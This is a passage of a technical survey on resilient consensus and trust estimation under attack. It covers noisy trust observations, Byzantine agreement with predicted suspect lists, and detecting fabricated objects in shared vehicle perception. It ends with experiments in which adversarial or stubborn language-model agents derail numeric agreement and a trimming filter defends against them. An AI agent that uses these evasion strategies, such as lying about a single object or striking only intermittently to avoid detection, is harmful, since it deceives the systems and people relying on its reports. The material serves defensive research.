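A fingerprint is evidence of who sent a message, not of whether its content is true. If D sends 50 from one radio under one name, it has its own profile and passes the test. An attacker with a real transmitter in a different place for each identity should pass too. Radio signals can still expose some false content. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) mentions agents that misreport their location, which a receiver can check against the direction of the signal. To check D's temperature reading, the other nodes would need something else, such as a camera that shows whether there is a fire.

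### Adding up noisy signs

Because a single observation can mislead, Yemini and colleagues have node i keep a running sum for each neighbour j:

β_ij(t) = Σ_k (α_ij(k) − 1/2)

where α_ij(k) is the trust observation in round k and the sum runs from round 0 to round t. Node i trusts j in any round in which the sum is zero or more. It gives all trusted neighbours the same weight and the others none.

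Suppose the observations average 0.7 for honest neighbours and 0.3 for malicious ones. Node A's first five observations of B and D might look like this:

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Running sum for B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Of D | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Running sum for D | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

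The second observation of each neighbour is misleading. B's sum stays positive, but D's rises just above zero, so A trusts D for one round.

Such errors become rarer as observations accumulate. After n observations, the probability that a neighbour's sum is on the wrong side of zero is at most e^(−2nd²), where d is the distance between the mean observation and 1/2. In the example d is 0.2, which makes this bound 45 percent after 10 observations, 1.8 percent after 50 and 0.03 percent after 100. Because the bound depends on d², a node would need 16 times as many observations to reach the same bound if the means were 0.55 and 0.45.

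The sum does not depend on the value a neighbour sends. If D always sends 11, which trimming and RepC barely detect, it loses A's trust as quickly as if it sent 50, provided the observations are equally clear. Yemini and colleagues simulated both kinds of attack. In one, the malicious nodes sent the highest value allowed. Methods that reject outliers could easily detect such extreme values, so in the other attack the nodes sent values near the honest average with a small added drift.

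### Why a malicious majority does not prevent agreement

Yemini and colleagues prove that the honest nodes reach agreement with probability one, however many malicious nodes there are, as long as the honest nodes form a connected network among themselves. The proof has three steps:

1. A node judges each neighbour by that neighbour's own observations, so malicious neighbours cannot outvote honest ones.
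2. The probability of misjudging a neighbour falls exponentially, so the probabilities for all rounds add up to a finite number. By a standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, each node then makes only finitely many errors, with probability one.
3. After the last error, every honest node averages with exactly its honest neighbours, and the ordinary convergence argument applies.

This method needs far fewer links than trimming. W-MSR stalls on the six honest nodes in two triangles, but with this method they would agree on a common value even if each also had a hundred malicious neighbours. The analysis also covers Byzantine nodes.

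The theorem requires the observations to be independent across both rounds and pairs of nodes. This is a strong assumption that may not hold in practice. If a wall distorts a neighbour's radio profile in one round, it will probably distort it in the next, and a hundred observations with the same error provide little more information than one.

The theorem also does not specify which value the honest nodes agree on. It guarantees only that this value lies within the range of all nodes' values, including those of malicious nodes, because errors in early rounds have lasting effects.

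Researchers have also applied the approach to other tasks. The survey *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) lists distributed optimization, in which nodes jointly search for the best solution to a problem. Noisy trust observations again allow honest nodes to find the solution that is best for the honest nodes alone.

### Waiting before the first average

The five observations of D show how an early error does lasting damage. Suppose that A, B and C start averaging after one observation, that they trust each other, and that only A ever misjudges D. In the first round they leave D out and reach 12. In the second round, A includes D's 50 and moves to 21.5. A then stops trusting D, but the three nodes now average 21.5, 12 and 12, so they end at 15.2. If they had waited for the third observation, A would have excluded D from the start and all three would have ended at 12.

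Yemini and colleagues therefore let the nodes collect T₀ observations before the first average. With L honest and M malicious nodes, and both means at a distance d from 1/2, the probability that any honest node misjudges any neighbour from then on is at most

L(L+M) e^(−2T₀d²) / (1 − e^(−2d²))

They use this to bound the distance between the final value and the one the honest nodes would have reached alone. The bound grows with the largest value a node may send and with the required certainty, and it shrinks exponentially as T₀ increases.

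For the four-node example, with d = 0.2 and no values above 50, the honest nodes need about 160 to 170 observations before the bound guarantees, with 95 percent probability, a result within 1 of the correct value, 12. The range is due to a constant that differs by a factor of two between the theorem and its proof. After ten observations, the bound is far larger than 50 and so guarantees nothing. The number of malicious nodes has little effect, since ten times as many would add at most 29 rounds.

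The bound is loose because it has to hold even for observations that jump between 0 and 1. Yemini and colleagues' simulations had 15 honest nodes, observations with means of 0.55 and 0.45, and delays of up to 150 rounds. For 150 observations, the bound guarantees only that the probability of misjudging one neighbour is at most 47 percent. In the middle of their three noise settings, where the observations were spread evenly over a range of 0.4, the actual probability is below one in a million. Yemini and colleagues show that a node can use tighter bounds if it knows the variance of its observations. Bennett's inequality, one of those they cite, gives an upper bound of about 0.07 percent here.

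A fixed delay is hard to choose if the nodes do not know how many rounds they will have. Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-Based Resilient Consensus*, replace it with a gradual transition. Each node starts averaging at once but holds on to its starting value:

x_i(t+1) = λ_t x_i(0) + (1 − λ_t) Σ_j w_ij(t) x_j(t)

Here the sum includes node i itself, and the weights come from the running sums as before. The *confidence parameter* λ_t is c e^(−γt), with c between 0 and 1, so it starts high and decays over time. While λ_t is high, a misjudged neighbour has little influence.

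With c = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, A's error in the second round moves the final value to 12.6 instead of 15.2. When the error occurs, A still gives its starting value a weight of 55 percent, so the 50 counts for less. In later rounds, the starting values pull all three nodes part of the way back.

If λ stayed constant, as in earlier methods, the nodes' different starting values would keep influencing them, and they would not agree. Because λ_t decreases fast enough for its sum over all rounds to be finite, Ballotta and Yemini can prove that the honest nodes agree with probability one. They conclude that λ_t should decrease about as fast as nodes learn to classify their neighbours. Noisier observations require a slower decrease, which also delays agreement.

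### Attackers that strike only now and then

The running sums work because a malicious neighbour's observations are low on average. Akgün and colleagues consider an attacker that misbehaves only in some rounds and otherwise produces the same observations as an honest node. If observations average 0.7 in honest rounds and 0.3 in malicious ones, an attacker that misbehaves in a fifth of the rounds has an average observation of 0.62. Its running sum keeps growing, and its neighbours become increasingly certain that it is honest. In this example, any attacker that misbehaves in less than half of the rounds avoids being excluded in the long run.

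Akgün and colleagues compare neighbours with each other instead of with 1/2. In every round, each honest node does the following:

1. It adds up all its observations of each neighbour.
2. It finds the neighbour with the highest total, the most trusted one.
3. It excludes every neighbour whose total is more than ξ_t below the highest.

Two honest neighbours have the same expected total, so their totals differ only by chance, and this difference typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds. An attacker's total falls further behind, on average, with every attack. The threshold ξ_t has to grow faster than the chance differences but more slowly than the attacker's lag. The most trusted neighbour may be malicious, but the comparison still works because a malicious neighbour's expected total is never higher than an honest one's. The method needs every honest node to have at least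 one honest neighbour, which is guaranteed if the honest nodes form a connected network.

One suitable threshold is

ξ_t = √((1+ε)(t+1) ln(t+1))

Akgün and colleagues prove that if each attacker's expected lag eventually stays above about twice this threshold, then with probability one the honest nodes eventually classify all their neighbours correctly and agree. Attackers may coordinate, and each may decide when to strike based on its own past strikes. They may also strike less and less often, as long as the probability of a strike falls more slowly than 1/√t. Akgün and colleagues claim that the proof covers any ε above zero, but they treat a factor of 1/2 in an exponent as if it multiplied the whole expression, so the argument as written requires ε to be greater than 1. Thresholds that grow like a power of t between t^0.5 and t, which the team used in an earlier conference paper, avoid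 the problem.

For means of 0.7 and 0.3 and ε = 1.1, the attacker's expected lag passes the threshold after the following number of rounds:

| Share of rounds with a strike | Rounds until the lag passes the threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 52 |
| 50% | 300 |
| 20% | 2,600 |
| 5% | 58,000 |

Detection that takes this long may come too late. Suppose D sends 50 in a fifth of the rounds and behaves like an honest node in the others. Each false value moves A, B and C a quarter of the remaining distance to 50, so after 20 false values, or about 100 rounds, all three are almost at 50. If they then exclude D, they do not move back. Akgün and colleagues acknowledge that the agreed value can lie outside the honest range.

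The nodes can again wait before they start averaging, but this helps only if the attacker strikes during the wait. If D behaves well until the first average, its total is as high as an honest node's when the averaging begins. Akgün and colleagues assume that attackers strike often enough from the first round when they estimate how quickly classification succeeds.

### Faster exact agreement with a list of suspects

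A node that has classified its neighbours effectively has a list of suspects. Software that monitors a network for unusual behaviour produces similar lists, which also contain mistakes. In *Byzantine Agreement with Predictions*, Ben-David, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2025) asked whether such lists can speed up exact agreement without endangering it when the lists are wrong.

Each of the n nodes receives a list that marks every node as honest or bad, and the lists may differ. Let B be the total number of wrong entries in the honest nodes' lists, and f the actual number of bad nodes. Without signatures and with fewer than a third of the nodes bad, the protocol finishes within a number of rounds proportional to the smaller of B/n + 1 and f. If B is larger than the order of n^1.5, only the limit based on f applies. With signatures, the protocol can benefit from the lists for any B and tolerate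 almost half of the nodes being bad, but it sends more messages.

If 33 of 100 nodes are bad, no protocol without lists can always finish in fewer than 34 rounds. When each of the 67 honest nodes has a list with two mistakes, Ben-David and colleagues' lower bound falls to 3 rounds, and their protocol stays within a constant factor of that bound.

The protocol works as follows:

1. The nodes exchange their lists, and each node treats another as honest if a majority of the lists do. In the example, at least 17 honest lists have to be wrong about the same node for this vote to misjudge it. The 134 mistakes can therefore lead to at most 7 misjudged nodes.
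2. The nodes take turns as leaders who try to bring everyone to the same value, and those that look honest go first. The honest nodes may still disagree slightly about who looks honest, so they follow a small group of leaders at a time instead of a single one.
3. After each attempt, they check whether all honest nodes already hold the same value.
4. They first assume that the vote misjudged one node, then two, then four, and so on. At each stage they also run an ordinary protocol for a similar number of rounds, so that bad lists cannot delay them much.

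The lists save rounds, but the protocol still needs many messages. Even if every list is perfect, there are cases in which the honest nodes send on the order of n + F² messages, where F is the largest number of bad nodes the protocol has to tolerate. An honest node does not know that its list is perfect, and the protocol also has to work when the list is wrong. If a node could decide after hearing from only a few others, those few might all be bad in another run, even though its list calls them honest, and could cut it off from the rest. To rule this out, on the order of F nodes each have to receive on the order of F messages. Ben-David and colleagues, who extend an older argument by Dolev and Reischuk, remark that checking an agreement seems to take as many messages as reaching one.

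### Tolerating more bad nodes

A good list can also let a network withstand more bad nodes, but only by making the network less safe when the list is bad. Dallot, Melnyk and colleagues (2026) worked out this trade-off in *Resilient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* for a single shared list of honest nodes. The operator chooses α, the share of bad nodes that the network should withstand if the list is right. The listed nodes run an ordinary agreement protocol among themselves, and the others adopt the result. If the list is short, the nodes add members until the group has about 1.5(1−α)n, so that a few bad nodes cannot take it over.

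For 100 nodes, this gives the following numbers of tolerable bad nodes:

| α | List correct | List wrong, no signatures | List wrong, with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 24 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 4 | 9 |

Without any list, the network withstands up to 33 bad nodes, or 49 with signatures. For α = 0.8 and no signatures, the group has at least 29 members. If 80 nodes are bad and the list is right, the group consists of the 20 honest nodes and 9 bad ones. If the list is completely wrong but only 9 nodes are bad, at most 9 of the group's members are bad. In both cases, fewer than a third of the members are bad, as the ordinary protocol requires.

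Dallot and colleagues prove that no protocol achieves a better trade-off. Bad lists only caused delays for Ben-David and colleagues, so they could protect against them by running an ordinary protocol as a back-up. That does not work here, because the nodes cannot detect that the list-based protocol has failed and so do not know when to use the back-up.

A few mistakes in the list do limited harm. Without signatures, each wrong entry lowers the number of bad nodes the network can tolerate by one, so a network with α = 0.8 and five wrong entries still tolerates 75 bad nodes. With signatures, every two wrong entries lower the number by one.

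The trade-off is much harsher if each node has its own list. A protocol that tolerates half of the nodes being bad when the lists are right cannot guarantee agreement when the lists are wrong, even if only one node is bad. Dallot and colleagues leave open what is possible without signatures when between a third and a half of the nodes are bad.

Ben-David (2026), in *Decoupling Faults from Uncertainty*, avoids this result by assuming that no honest node's list has more than k wrong entries, though the lists may differ. Agreement is then possible without signatures if n is at least F + 4k + 1. With 100 nodes and up to five wrong entries per list, the network tolerates 79 bad nodes instead of 33. The assumption helps only if k is less than half of F, since otherwise an ordinary protocol tolerates at least as many bad nodes.

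Each node sorts all nodes by its list, with the apparently honest ones first, and listens mainly to the first 4k+1, here 21. Any two participating honest nodes listen to at least 2k+1 of the same honest nodes, here 11, which is enough to keep their decisions consistent. Nodes that rank too low in their own order stay out and wait for the result. The scheme also saves messages. If k grows more slowly than the square root of n, the number of messages grows more slowly than n², even when a fixed share of the nodes is bad.

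These savings are possible because the protocol only has to work when each honest node's list contains at most k mistakes. If one honest node's list contains k+1, agreement is no longer guaranteed. Ben-David acknowledges that practical detectors generally cannot enforce such a limit, since a bad node may behave honestly until the decisive round.

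## Vehicles that share what they see: trust in agents and in single objects

In *collaborative perception*, nearby vehicles and roadside sensors share what they detect by radio so that each can learn of objects its own sensors miss. For example, a parked van can block one vehicle's lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, while a vehicle on the other side of the van may detect the cyclist behind it. Unlike a message in a consensus network, which is a single number, each report covers many objects, so a vehicle can report nine objects correctly and falsify the tenth.

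Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, distinguish three designs by what vehicles send each other. In *early fusion*, vehicles send raw sensor data. In *intermediate fusion*, they send features, the half-processed output of a neural network, which the receiver merges before looking for objects. In *late fusion*, they send lists of detected objects.

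A false message can add an object that does not exist, remove a real one, or shift a real one's position. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies the third attack. Zhang and colleagues tested the first two in simulated traffic with three to five vehicles, one of them the attacker. In late fusion, the attacker added an object in 98.7 percent of attempts but removed one in only 0.3 percent, because an object stays on the merged list as long as one honest vehicle reports it. In intermediate fusion, the attacker added an object in 90.0 percent of attempts and removed one in 99.3 percent, since manipulated features can hide an object even when honest vehicles see it.

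### Why honest vehicles disagree

Suppose vehicle A reports a cyclist and vehicle B does not. A may have invented the cyclist or B may be hiding it, but a van may also be blocking B's view. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, measured the errors of single vehicles in simulated traffic and found that most of the wrongly detected or missed objects were more than 50 metres away, and that most of the errors were brief. Vehicles also scan at slightly different moments and do not know their own positions exactly, so they may place the same car in slightly different spots.

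B's failure to report the cyclist is therefore evidence that no cyclist is there only if B should have seen that spot. Judging that requires a *field-of-view model*. Earlier systems often assumed a fixed circle around each sensor, which would penalise B for missing a cyclist behind a van. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) recalculate the visible area for every frame (one round of sensor data). They project the lidar points onto the ground and take the farthest point in each direction as the limit of the vehicle's view in that direction.

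Zhang and colleagues compare visible areas directly. Each vehicle shares a map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. If one vehicle marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied, one of them is wrong. A detected object in an area marked as free was probably invented, and an area marked as occupied without a detected object suggests that someone removed one. They report that this method detects 91.5 percent of attacks with under 3 percent false positives, but their breakdown by attack gives lower detection rates of 80 to 85 percent for added objects and about 40 percent for removed ones. A conflict between maps does not show which vehicle is wrong. A majority vote can help if most vehicles are honest, and so can a record of how often each vehicle has agreed with the others.

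### Trust as a Beta distribution

A simple record consists of two numbers, α for agreements and β for disagreements. They define a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each level of reliability between 0 and 1 is. Its mean, α/(α+β), is the trust score. A newcomer might start with α = β = 1, which gives a score of 0.5.

After 8 agreements and 2 disagreements, the score is 9/12 = 0.75. After 80 agreements and 20 disagreements, it is 81/102 = 0.794. The second score rests on more evidence, so another disagreement lowers it only to 0.786, while the first falls to 0.692.

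A long good record would thus protect a vehicle that an attacker has just taken over. To prevent this, the record can fade towards its starting values:

α_t = (1−ω) α_(t−1) + ω α_0

and likewise for β. With ω = 0.1, the record of 80 agreements and 20 disagreements shrinks to about a third of its size in ten frames without new evidence. Its score barely changes, falling from 0.79 to 0.78, but the next disagreement now lowers the score by 0.02 instead of 0.008.

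### How MATE judges agents and objects together

To judge an agent, the system needs to know which objects are real, and to judge an object, it needs to know which agents are reliable. MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator of Hallyburton and Pajic, keeps a separate Beta record for every agent and every tracked object and uses each kind of record to update the other. Agents send their positions, tracked objects and fields of view to a central computer, which Hallyburton and Pajic assume is trustworthy. In every frame, it does the following:

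1. It lets all records fade a little and matches each agent's objects with its own merged list.
2. It updates the trust in each object. An agent that reports the object adds to α, and one that should see it but does not report it adds to β. Each addition equals the agent's trust score.
3. It updates the trust in each agent. If the agent reports an object with trust v, this counts as v of an agreement and 1−v of a disagreement. If the agent should see the object but omits it, the two shares are swapped. Objects whose trust is uncertain count for slightly less.
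4. It multiplies clearly negative evidence by a penalty factor, so that agents lose trust faster than they gain it.

For example, suppose A, B, C and D each start with α = 8 and β = 2, and D reports a phantom car on a stretch of road that the other three can see is empty. Without fading and the penalty factor, the scores develop as follows:

| | Start | After 1 frame | After 10 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
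| Phantom car | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

MATE also lowers its trust in the honest agents slightly, because as long as it rates the phantom object as partly credible, it counts their failure to report that object as partly wrong.

During fusion, the computer flags objects with low trust but continues to track them, because it uses them to score the agents. It also multiplies each correction to an object's estimated position by the reporting agent's trust, raised to an adjustable power. With a power of 1, D's score of 0.54 roughly halves its influence. This limits the damage if D gradually shifts the position it reports for a real car.

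Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four agents at busy junctions and ten frames per second. They first tuned it on hundreds of randomly generated attacks. They then examined three cases in detail, using an error measure that combines wrong positions with missing and extra objects:

- **One agent added stationary phantoms.** MATE removed 94 percent of the extra error the attack had caused in the merged picture.
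- **Two of the four agents added moving phantoms.** The error fell by 76 percent on average, to near its level without an attack.
- **One agent hid two objects.** The merged picture hardly changed even without MATE, because other agents saw the objects, but MATE quickly lowered its trust in the agent.

The results show that MATE can work when half of the agents are bad. But three selected cases give little evidence of how often it flags honest agents, and they don't show what happens when an attacker reports many objects correctly and lies about only one.

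### How true reports hide a lie

Liu and colleagues call this weakness *cross-object evidence dilution*. MATE keeps one record per agent, so correct reports about harmless objects offset lies about a dangerous one. Suppose D hides one approaching car in every frame but correctly reports all other objects. If each report counts as one agreement or disagreement, starting from α = β = 1, D's trust is:

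| Other objects per frame | After 20 frames | After 200 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Watching D for longer does not help, because its score approaches the share of its reports that are true. D and an honest vehicle that misses a random tenth of the objects both end up at 0.90, so they are indistinguishable. A larger penalty would lower both scores equally. When Liu and colleagues quadrupled MATE's penalty, the share of attackers adding one object that it detected rose from 11 to 36 percent, but the share of honest agents it flagged rose from 10 to 32 percent.

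Added objects cause a second problem for MATE, because the attacker's own reports make its phantom more credible. In the phantom car example, trust in the phantom after ten frames would be about 0.04 instead of 0.24 if MATE left out D's reports.

### Separate evidence for each object

SABER, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds a second level to MATE. It keeps MATE's trust score for each agent and also examines pairs of one agent and one object:

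1. It considers only objects within a set distance of at least one agent, because errors about distant objects are common and less dangerous.
2. It looks for persistent errors. Each pair has a running total that rises when the agent omits the object or reports something that matches no established object, and falls when the agent agrees with the others. The total cannot fall below zero.
3. If the total reaches a threshold, SABER opens a separate Beta record for the pair. It compares the agent's reports about the object with the other agents' evidence and leaves out everything that depends on the agent's own reports. If the others are evenly divided, the comparison has no weight. SABER also counts recent contradictions from before it opened the record.
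4. The agent's final trust is its MATE score or its lowest pair score, whichever is lower. SABER flags the agent if this falls below 0.1.
5. It stops examining a pair once the agent has agreed with the others about that object for long enough.

The step sizes in the running total depend on how often honest agents err. If they err in 5 percent of frames and SABER is set to detect an error rate of 50 percent, each error adds 2.3 and each agreement subtracts 0.64. With a threshold of 6, three errors in a row open a record, while four agreements in a row cancel a single honest error.

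In the dilution example, D's separate record for the hidden car would stay at 0.05 after 20 frames, however many other objects D reported correctly. The rule of taking the lowest score can also penalize honest vehicles. An honest vehicle that persistently misses one object loses trust for all its reports, and each additional object makes such a miss more likely. Liu and colleagues' theoretical limit on additional false alarms likewise adds up the risks from all the objects an agent reports on.

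### SABER against three rivals

Liu and colleagues compared SABER with MATE on 688 attacks in OPV2V, a simulated dataset, with three to five agents per scene. In each attack, one agent behaved honestly for ten frames and then added or removed one to three objects for another ten. For intermediate fusion, where SABER first converts each sender's features into a list of objects, they also compared it with two other methods.

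*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROBOSAC, a method in which a vehicle picks a random group of teammates and compares what it detects with their help to what it detects alone. If the two results differ too much, it tries another group. If a fifth of the teammates are attackers, 12 attempts give the vehicle a 99 percent chance of finding a group of five without an attacker. But teammates are useful because they see things the vehicle does not, so the comparison has to allow for some differences and can easily miss a single false object among ten.

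In *From Threat to Trust*, Wang, Muller and colleagues developed LUCIA, which gives less weight to a sender whose features differ from the receiver's. LUCIA averages this difference over the whole map, which can hide a small local change.

The table shows the share of attackers each method flagged at the end of an attack on one object, followed by the share of honest agents it flagged:

| Attack | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | MATE | SABER |
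|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, remove | – | – | 97% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
| Late fusion, add | – | – | 11% / 10% | 100% / 6% |
| Intermediate, remove | 4% / 4% | 30% / 28% | 95% / 26% | 86% / 1% |
| Intermediate, add | 2% / 2% | 27% / 27% | 34% / 21% | 88% / 1% |
| Intermediate, remove with SOMBRA | 5% / 4% | 91% / 3% | 97% / 27% | 86% / 2% |

The third and fourth rows use an attack by Zhang and colleagues. Under this attack, ROBOSAC and LUCIA flag attackers about as often as honest agents, so a flag is almost no evidence that an agent is an attacker. LUCIA easily detects the SOMBRA attack because SOMBRA changes features across the whole map. Wang and colleagues developed both LUCIA and SOMBRA. Against a weaker attack that often failed to change the object list, SABER detected only about half of the attackers.

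MATE detects more removals than SABER but flags many more honest agents, including 22 to 28 percent before any attack has begun. Part of this gap may come from Liu and colleagues' fixed thresholds. A fairer measure, which needs no threshold, is how often a random attacker scores lower than a random honest agent. For removal in late fusion, this is 94 percent for MATE and 98 percent for SABER. SABER's advantage is clearest for added objects, or phantoms, where the figures are 53 percent for MATE, barely above chance, and 96 percent for SABER.

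Much of this advantage comes from leaving out the agent's own reports. When Liu and colleagues included them again and kept the threshold of 0.1, SABER detected none of the phantoms and only 6 percent of the removals in late fusion. When they instead gave each agent one shared record, it still detected 75 percent of the phantoms and 69 percent of the removals. Adjusting the thresholds restored detection to at least 90 percent, but both variants then flagged more honest agents than the full method.

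### When the other vehicles cannot settle it

MATE and SABER check a report against what other agents see, so several attackers can corroborate each other's false reports. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that a phantom object is harder to identify when several coordinated agents report it. SABER assumes there is only one attacker.

SABER's rule of leaving out an agent's own reports does not help if agents A and B are honest, C and D report the same phantom car, and all four have equal trust. When SABER evaluates C, the reports from A and B contradict the phantom and only D's supports it, so C appears to be lying. When it evaluates A, the reports from C and D support the phantom and only B's contradicts it, so A appears to be hiding a car. All four lose the same amount of trust. A roadside sensor with a higher starting trust could break the tie, much as Liu and Baras's headers strengthen honest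 opinions in a sensor network.

In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for several attackers and even for false data in the receiver's own sensors. Their method compares each frame with the previous one, somewhat as an innovation test compares a measurement with a prediction. They found that consecutive lists of objects had a similarity of about 0.8 without an attack and rarely more than 0.3 during one.

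In every frame, the method divides the vehicles into two groups and checks whether each group's result is similar enough to the last reliable frame. A vehicle whose groups always fail is probably an attacker. The share of checks that succeed indicates the number of attackers, since a random group contains none of k attackers with a probability of about 1/2^k. The method needs only about 2.5 checks per frame regardless of the number of vehicles, but it assumes the first frame is correct. A single phantom among many real objects would also hardly lower the similarity.

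Comparing reports does not help when only one vehicle can see the object. If only D can see behind the van, no other vehicle can confirm a cyclist that D reports or notice one that D hides. If one honest vehicle can also see there, its report may contradict D's, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SABER may be unable to resolve the conflict. D's correct reports about other cars do not show that it is honest about the cyclist, because an attacker can be truthful about everything else. A receiver that waits for confirmation will ignore the objects for which it most needs other vehicles' reports.

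An attacker can also exploit the field-of-view model by declaring that the cyclist is outside its view, so that its failure to report the cyclist no longer counts against it. Liu and colleagues exclude this attack because it withholds information without adding anything false. Hallyburton and Pajic leave it to future work, although they expect a false field of view to cause detectable disagreements.

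### Brief encounters

Two cars that approach each other at 50 km/h and can each see 50 metres have overlapping views for about seven seconds. At the usual 10 to 20 frames per second, that gives SABER 70 to 140 frames, which is enough to detect a persistent lie, though it can miss a brief one. In late fusion, it detected 1 percent of attackers that had added an object for 5 frames, 27 percent after 7 frames and 100 percent after 10. It detected 75 percent of attackers that had removed an object for 5 frames.

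Some attacks have to last longer to work. Liu and colleagues cite a tracker that drops an established object only after 60 missed frames, or two seconds at its frame rate. But an attacker that moves its phantom object every five frames could keep lying, because SABER does not combine the evidence about different objects in its pair records. MATE's pooled score combines that evidence, but it can again be diluted.

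Vehicles that meet only once also cannot build a reputation with each other. Liu and colleagues reset all trust scores after 30 frames, so their results do not show whether a longer memory would help. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest giving newcomers an uncertain starting score to limit their early influence. Li and colleagues avoid individual records. In changing groups, their vehicle estimates only what share of its teammates is bad and uses that estimate to test new groups, but this method assumes the share stays the same from one group to the next.

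## Language-model agents agreeing on a number

Several research teams have had language-model agents play a game much like the four-node example. Each agent starts with a number, sees the numbers the others propose and answers with a new one. The group succeeds if all honest agents end up with the same number. A node in a consensus network computes its next value by a fixed rule, whereas an agent reads the numbers in a prompt and can answer with any number.

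In an early study, *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), Chen, Ji and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 agents random numbers between 0 and 100 and asked them to agree on one number, without telling them how. Most agents chose to average. Across 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the final number was usually close to the average of the starting numbers.

In other runs, two agents sometimes adopted each other's number in every round and so kept swapping numbers. In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others were about to move to 81, so it moved there itself and the rest followed. When Chen and colleagues told one agent to be stubborn, it pulled the others to its own number, as D does in the four-node network. Several stubborn agents could split the group into clusters.

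### Groups that run out of time

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, set a stricter task and added attackers. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. There are three possible outcomes:

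- *valid consensus*, if the game ends by vote, all honest agents hold the same number, and at least one of them started with it;
- *invalid consensus*, if it ends by vote in any other way;
- *no consensus*, if time runs out.

No agent gains anything from one number rather than another. Even so, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs without attackers ended in valid consensus:

| Runs without attackers | Valid consensus |
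|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible attackers | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt says there are none | 75.4% |

The warning alone may not explain the difference between the last two rows, because the second prompt also told the agents to trust each other.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. Each attacker sends everyone the same message, so it is malicious rather than Byzantine. A single attacker made the success rate collapse. In nearly all the failures, the group ran out of time rather than stopping on a wrong value.

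The rules of the game account for some of this. In the four-node example, W-MSR brings A, B and C to 13, which would be invalid here because none of them started at 13. A group can also time out after its honest agents have all reached the same number, if too few of them vote to stop. With four attackers voting to continue, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop. One line of their instructions also required *all* agents to propose the same value to win, which a single attacker can prevent, although another line required this only of the honest agents.

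Success rates are much higher in some other games. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a version without votes, in which any common number counts as agreement. Groups without an attacker agreed within ten rounds in 46 percent of runs with Qwen3.5-9B, but in 77 to 97 percent with six other models.

### Trimming the list before the model reads it

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether trimming helps such groups. Their main experiment had 15 honest agents and a varying number of attackers, all linked to each other and running on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent had access only to its own number and the proposals from the previous round. The group succeeded if all honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds.

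The filter is a short program that runs before the model. It sorts the numbers an agent has received, deletes the F lowest and the F highest, and puts the rest into the prompt. In the four-node network with F = 1, it would delete 12 and 50 from A's list, and the model would read 14 and A's own number, 10. This is closer to the older MSR algorithms than to W-MSR, because the program trims both ends of the list regardless of the agent's own number.

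Anand and Pappas first set F to the true number of attackers. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each figure in the table comes from ten runs:

| Temperature | Filter | No attackers | 2 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Yes | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | No | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | Yes | – | 100% | 100% |
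| 0.7 | No | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Yes | – | 100% | 90% |

With six or nine attackers, the unfiltered groups agreed in at most one run out of ten, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

In practice, nobody knows the exact number of attackers. Anand and Pappas therefore fixed F at 6 and tested groups with zero, two and four attackers. The filtered groups agreed in every run, while the unfiltered groups agreed in 60, 30 and 20 percent of runs, respectively. Even with no attackers, the program deletes 12 of the 14 numbers an agent receives, so the agent reads only two numbers from the middle of the list. This probably makes the task easier for a small model.

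Overestimating F can prevent agreement, as it did with F = 2 in the four-node network. But F = 6 is not too high for 15 agents, because W-MSR itself would work on a fully connected network of that size even with F = 7. The test therefore shows that the filter tolerates a moderate overestimate.

The filter made little difference in a second network, which had many links but not all possible ones. Anand and Pappas checked whether this network met a condition for trimming algorithms from *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012), by Vaidya, Tseng and Liang. It did for up to four attackers, but not for five. With four or fewer, however, the agents already agreed in most runs without the filter, so there was little to improve.

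Anand and Pappas suggest that the dense links had already made the group robust. Density cannot be the whole explanation, because unfiltered groups often failed with only two attackers in the fully connected network, which has even more links.

### How far to trust the result

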